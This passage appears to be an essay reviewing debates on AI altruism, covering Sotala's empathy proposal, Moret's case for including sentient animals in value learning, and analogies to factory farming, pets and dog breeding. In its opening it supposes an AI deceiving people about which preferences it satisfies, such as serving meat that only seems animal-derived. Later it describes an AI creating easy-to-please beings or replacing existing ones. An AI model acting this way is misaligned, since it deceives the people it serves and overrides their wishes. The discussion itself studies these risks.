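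The reader expected an AI with real empathy for humans to face similar conflicts with our wishes, and to find larger and stranger compromises. For example, it might care about the animals we eat and give us meat that only seemed to come from them. The AI would then be deciding which of our preferences to satisfy and which only to appear to satisfy, even if this particular deception seems harmless. The reader thought such a future might lack much that we value, but would still be better than one in which the AI didn't care about us.

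Sotala's definition includes no rule for weighing one recipient against another. When the cat and the mouse can't both get what they want, the result depends on how rewarding the AI finds each outcome, which either a person or training has to determine.

### Altruism that moves on from humans

Another reader worried that an altruistic AI might conclude from some theory about parallel universes that most minds are nothing like ours, and fulfil their preferences instead of favouring humans. Sotala replied that the kind of simulation he had in mind naturally applies to humans and animals that actually exist. He thought people rarely feel moved to help beings in other universes because they are rewarded by the effects they expect to see in their own world.

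The reader admitted that the example was exaggerated and offered a milder one, in which the AI decides that insects matter as much as people. For both examples, the reader argued that "agents in general" is a simpler idea than "existing humans", so altruism towards agents in general is more likely to survive an AI's reflection on its own values. The reader also pointed out that very altruistic people have neglected those around them for animals, future generations, dead ancestors, gods or nations.

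Those examples weaken Sotala's reply, because they show that people do care about beings no one has ever met, and sometimes about beings that don't exist. His answer may describe most people most of the time, but the exceptions tend to be people who have thought hard about whom they should help, and a very capable AI would probably do a lot of thinking. This resembles Habryka's disagreement with Christiano over whether kindness would survive reflection, except that here the AI could keep the same concept of kindness and find more beings to apply it to.

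Whether this would be a failure is a separate question. From the point of view of an insect that can suffer, an AI that served only humans would be the defective one.

### Idealised preferences for every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues that an AI's concern should extend beyond humans from the start. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition starts only from what humans want, whereas Moret proposes including every being that can feel, or that has a non-negligible chance of being able to, along with future beings once they exist.

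Moret uses an analogy to answer the objection that this is unnecessary because wiser humans would care about animals anyway. Suppose a superintelligence acted only on what men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it, would want after long reflection. Reflection might lead those men or that executive to treat everyone else fairly, but few of the people left out would want to rely on that. Animals would have even less reason to, since humans already raise and kill them in enormous numbers for their taste.

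The AI would build a detailed model of a squirrel's mind and work out what that mind would want if it knew more and could reason better, without making any actual squirrel more intelligent. Moret admits that nobody has any idea what the result would look like, but doesn't see this as a reason to leave squirrels out.

The idea that an improved version's wishes represent the original's is harder to accept for a squirrel than for a person. Connie Rosati worried that a fully informed Marta would be a stranger to the real Marta. A squirrel able to reflect on its life would have gained nearly all of the abilities needed to do so from the improvement, so its conclusions might reflect how it was improved more than they reflect the squirrel. Simple wishes, such as not to be in pain, would probably survive any method of improvement, and much of Moret's argument depends only on these.

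Moret discusses several objections:

- Predators might give the AI violent goals. Moret replies that their victims would count too, and that the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any being can have.
- Most people would vote against the proposal. Moret replies that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to be represented, and that past generations would have voted to exclude many humans.
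- The AI might replace existing beings with their improved versions. Moret replies that the improvements apply only to the models, and that well-informed models would be unlikely to recommend killing everyone.

The reply about predators depends on how the AI adds up conflicting wishes, and the sheer number of animals could make that a problem. By one estimate, the world's soils contain about 440 billion billion nematodes, or some 55 billion for every human. If there were even a small chance that nematodes can feel, and the AI gave each one a billionth of the weight it gives a person, together they would still outweigh humanity by 55 to 1. Moret proposes who should be included, but the result could depend almost entirely on how much weight each receives.

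Including future beings creates another problem, which Moret does address. If an AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes that it could easily satisfy. This is present pseudo-niceness again, except that the AI creates new beings who are easy to please instead of changing the existing ones. Moret proposes that the AI choose each action according to the extrapolated wishes of those who exist at the time. New beings would count only once they existed, and the existing ones would foresee this when deciding whether to create them.

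Moret doesn't conclude that anyone should definitely try this. An AI built to care about digital minds might be more likely than an indifferent one to create many of them and misjudge whether they were suffering. Pushing the proposal against strong opposition could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

### How people treat animals

People are far more capable than other animals and often understand them well, so our treatment of them is the closest available example of how a powerful agent deals with much weaker ones. Moret uses factory farming as evidence of what may happen to beings whose interests count only as far as someone else cares about them. Farming also shows that understanding what animals want does little on its own to make people provide it. For example, fur farmers went on keeping mink in cages without pools after scientists established that mink badly want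 to swim.

But factory farming is better evidence about an AI that cares too little about people than about one that cares a great deal, because farmers were not trying to fulfil the preferences of mink. Sotala imagines an AI with no desire for fur or meat and no other motive strong enough to compete with its concern for people. Developers also choose how to train AI systems and can reject the ones that behave badly, whereas animals had no such control over humans.

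Pets are a fairer comparison, because their owners usually love them. Many dogs live longer and more comfortably than they could on their own. But vets see many overweight dogs whose owners kept giving them treats because the dogs were pleased to get them. A dog can't connect a biscuit with the arthritis it will have in five years, so its approval misleads even an owner who wants the best for it. Owners take better care of their dogs when they rely on a vet's advice rather than on how pleased the dog seems.

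People have also changed what animals want. Breeders have selected dogs for tameness over thousands of years, and many dogs now seem to prefer human company to that of other dogs. Most of us think this turned out well for dogs, although we are judging by the preferences of the animals we produced. The philosopher Paul Thompson has written about a more disturbing case, in which hens born blind because of a genetic mutation appear to cope with crowding better than sighted hens. If welfare means less distress, farmers who keep hens in crowded sheds should switch to blind ones. Most people find this repugnant, even though the blind hens would not miss their sight and no sighted hen would lose hers.

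Most improvements in how people treat animals have happened because other people objected. Hens could show researchers which floor they preferred, but they could not make anyone install it. The European Union's ban on the barest battery cages took effect in 2012, after decades of campaigning by people who could read the research, argue with farmers and vote. Those campaigners were as capable as the farmers they opposed. If an AI became as much more capable than us as we are than hens, only another AI that cared about us could defend our interests in the same way.
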